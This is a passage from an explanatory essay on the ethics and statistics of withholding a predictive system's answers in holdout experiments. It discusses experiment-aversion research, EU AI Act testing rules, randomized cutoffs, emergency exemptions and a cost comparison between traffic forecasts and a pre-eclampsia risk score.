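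Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute the statistics. They tested seven of the nine scenarios and report that a corrected analysis removes the effect in all seven. Their own research suggests that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst option. Objections to the policies being compared can look like a dislike of experiments. Suppose 20 people in 100 object to A and a different 20 object to B. If separate groups rate each proposal, 20% object to A, 20% to B and 40% to the experiment, which contains both, even though everyone who objects to the experiment already objects to one of the policies.

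Asking the same people about all three proposals can tell the two explanations apart. *Is randomization repugnant?* (2020) describes five such studies by Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer, who found that people often object to experiments even when they approve of both policies. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis concluded that this aversion is neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the same work included a direct replication, which reproduced the aversion perfectly. The six studies that cast doubt on it had changed the original scenarios in several ways. The aversion seems to be real in some settings, but nobody yet knows how common it is.

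These studies compare two policies that both sound reasonable, so they apply best to an operator who varies the wording of an answer. In a holdout, one option is no answer, and people who believe the answer helps will object to that option even outside an experiment. Both sides of the dispute would therefore predict resistance. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out. A hospital could honestly say this about a new alert. If it already believes in a score, it would have to say that the score probably helps and that the hospital wants to withhold it from a few people to keep it accurate for others.

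### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets conditions for testing certain high-risk systems on real people before the systems go on the market. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring and evaluating students. A national authority must approve the developer's plan, and the test must finish within six months, or twelve with an extension. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system recommends. Participants must give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Developers of law enforcement systems may test without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, provided the test does not harm the participants.

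These rules could cover a randomized trial before launch, but they do not seem to be written for withholding the answers of a system already in use. For such a system, research ethics rules and data protection law would largely determine whether people must consent. The EU also has separate rules for clinical investigations of medical devices.

The law may also delay the benefit of a holdout. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write that the EU treats each updated risk score as a new one that needs approval. A hospital there might hold patients out and then wait for permission to use what it learned. They write that American regulators have proposed letting developers update without seeking approval each time, and warn that this could let the bias from naive retraining go unnoticed.

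### Cheaper ways to withhold

**Delaying the answer** means nobody loses it for good. In the trial by Li and colleagues, the control classes got their AI tools a term later, so the comparison measures the effect of one term with the tools, but not whether the gains last once every class has them. For a single decision, a delay reveals *f*, the outcome without the answer, only for events that happen before the answer arrives. If a health service holds back its advice for two days, it learns how many people enter hospital within two days without it, but not how many would within a month. With pre-eclampsia, a delay long enough to reveal the risk would leave no time for aspirin to work.

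Withholding answers only where they change nothing is harmless but uninformative. In the example of the 10,000 health questions, an answer makes no difference to low-risk askers, so withholding it from them causes no admissions, but the hospital can already see their 5% admission rate in its ordinary records. Withholding an answer from a high-risk asker causes half an admission on average, and the records for these askers are wrong by 50 percentage points. Both numbers are the difference between *f*, the outcome without the answer, and *g*, the outcome with it, so the hospital has the most to learn about the people whom withholding harms most.

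The exception is a close decision, such as whether to give aspirin to a mother near the treatment threshold. She loses little overall if the answer is withheld, yet her outcome still provides information about *f*.

**Randomizing near a cutoff** targets these close cases. Suppose a hospital recommends aspirin to mothers with a risk score above 20%. The software could instead draw a separate cutoff for each mother at random between 15% and 25%. A mother with a score of 18% gets the recommendation if her cutoff is below 18%, which happens 30% of the time. For a mother with a score of 24%, the chance is 90%. The hospital logs these probabilities and can then use them to estimate outcomes with and without a recommendation for every score between 15% and 25%. A fixed cutoff would reveal the effect only at 20%. Mothers above 25% always get the recommendation, so the hospital learns nothing directly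 about what their risk would be without it.

**Informing and paying participants** makes withholding fairer, but it affects who takes part. People who refuse always get their answers, so the hospital learns about *f* only for those who agree. Suppose 30% of askers refuse, and 14% of the rest enter hospital when they get no answer. If no one got an answer, the share of all askers entering hospital could be anywhere from 9.8% to 39.8%. Asking in advance for permission to withhold some answers, without announcing each draw, at least avoids prompting people to look elsewhere when they are denied one. Payment may persuade more people to agree. It can reasonably compensate for lost time, but it cannot undo an illness, and it may attract mostly people who need the money.

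### The price of an exemption

Hospitals will probably want to exempt emergencies from any holdout. This removes much of the harm, but the exempt patients then have a withholding propensity of zero, so other patients can't be reweighted to represent them.

Suppose 500 of the 2,000 high-risk askers have emergencies. Without an answer, 90% of them would enter hospital, compared with 50% of the other 1,500. With an answer, the rate is 10% in both groups. If the system withholds 5% of answers to high-risk questions, about 25 people with emergencies and 75 other high-risk askers get no answer. This causes 20 extra admissions in the first group and 30 in the second, so exempting emergencies from withholding would prevent 40% of the extra admissions.

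The holdout then covers the remaining 9,500 askers, of whom 12.1% would enter hospital without an answer. The true admission rate without an answer for all 10,000 askers is 16%, but the holdout only narrows it to between 11.5%, if none of the 500 emergencies would lead to an admission, and 16.5%, if all of them would.

An analyst who wants a single number has to extrapolate. A model fitted to the other high-risk askers would give the emergencies a risk of 50%, and the overall estimate would be 14%. That error may be tolerable in an average, but it is more serious in a new risk score, which would rate the emergencies no higher than the other high-risk askers. The exemption that protected these patients could then lead doctors to underestimate the risk of similar patients the following year.

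Withholding answers with even a very small probability provides much more information than never withholding them. If the system withheld 1% of the answers to emergencies, about five people would go without, and four extra hospital admissions would be likely. If all five were admitted, the confidence interval for their risk would run from 48% to 100%, and the range for the overall rate would shrink from 5 points to about 2.6. A committee could reasonably decide that the narrower range is not worth four admissions, keep the exemption, and look for evidence elsewhere, such as in records from before the system was launched.

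### Who pays and who gains

Many organizations already randomize when little is at stake. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms test messages on users without consent, and that the risk is usually minimal. According to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, the hospital system NYU Langone completed ten randomized tests in a year, at an annual cost of $350,000. In one, rewording a prompt to doctors led them to prescribe more medication for quitting smoking.

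The traffic forecast from the previous section is a similar low-stakes case. Suppose a driver makes 400 trips a year, and the operator withholds the forecast on a random 5% of them, which adds 2 minutes each time. The table compares this with the holdout that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend for the pre-eclampsia score.

| | Traffic forecast | Pre-eclampsia score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers withheld | 5% of each driver's trips | About 3% of pregnancies |
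| Cost to a person | 40 minutes a year | About 1 extra case per 300 women held out (41 among some 12,700) |
| Who bears it | Every driver equally | The women whose scores the hospital withholds |
| Who gains | The same drivers, on their other 380 trips | Mostly women who become pregnant later |
| Improvement that would repay the cost | About 6 seconds per trip | About 1 case prevented per 9,400 women |

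Both improvements look achievable, so both holdouts could easily do more good than harm overall. The driver recovers her 40 minutes through better forecasts, as long as going without one on Monday doesn't affect her trip on Tuesday. But a woman who develops pre-eclampsia because she had no score doesn't benefit unless she has another pregnancy. Telling drivers about the experiment and letting them opt out seems enough. The hospital should ask each woman for consent beforehand, check the results as they come in, and be able to show that the new score is better for later patients.
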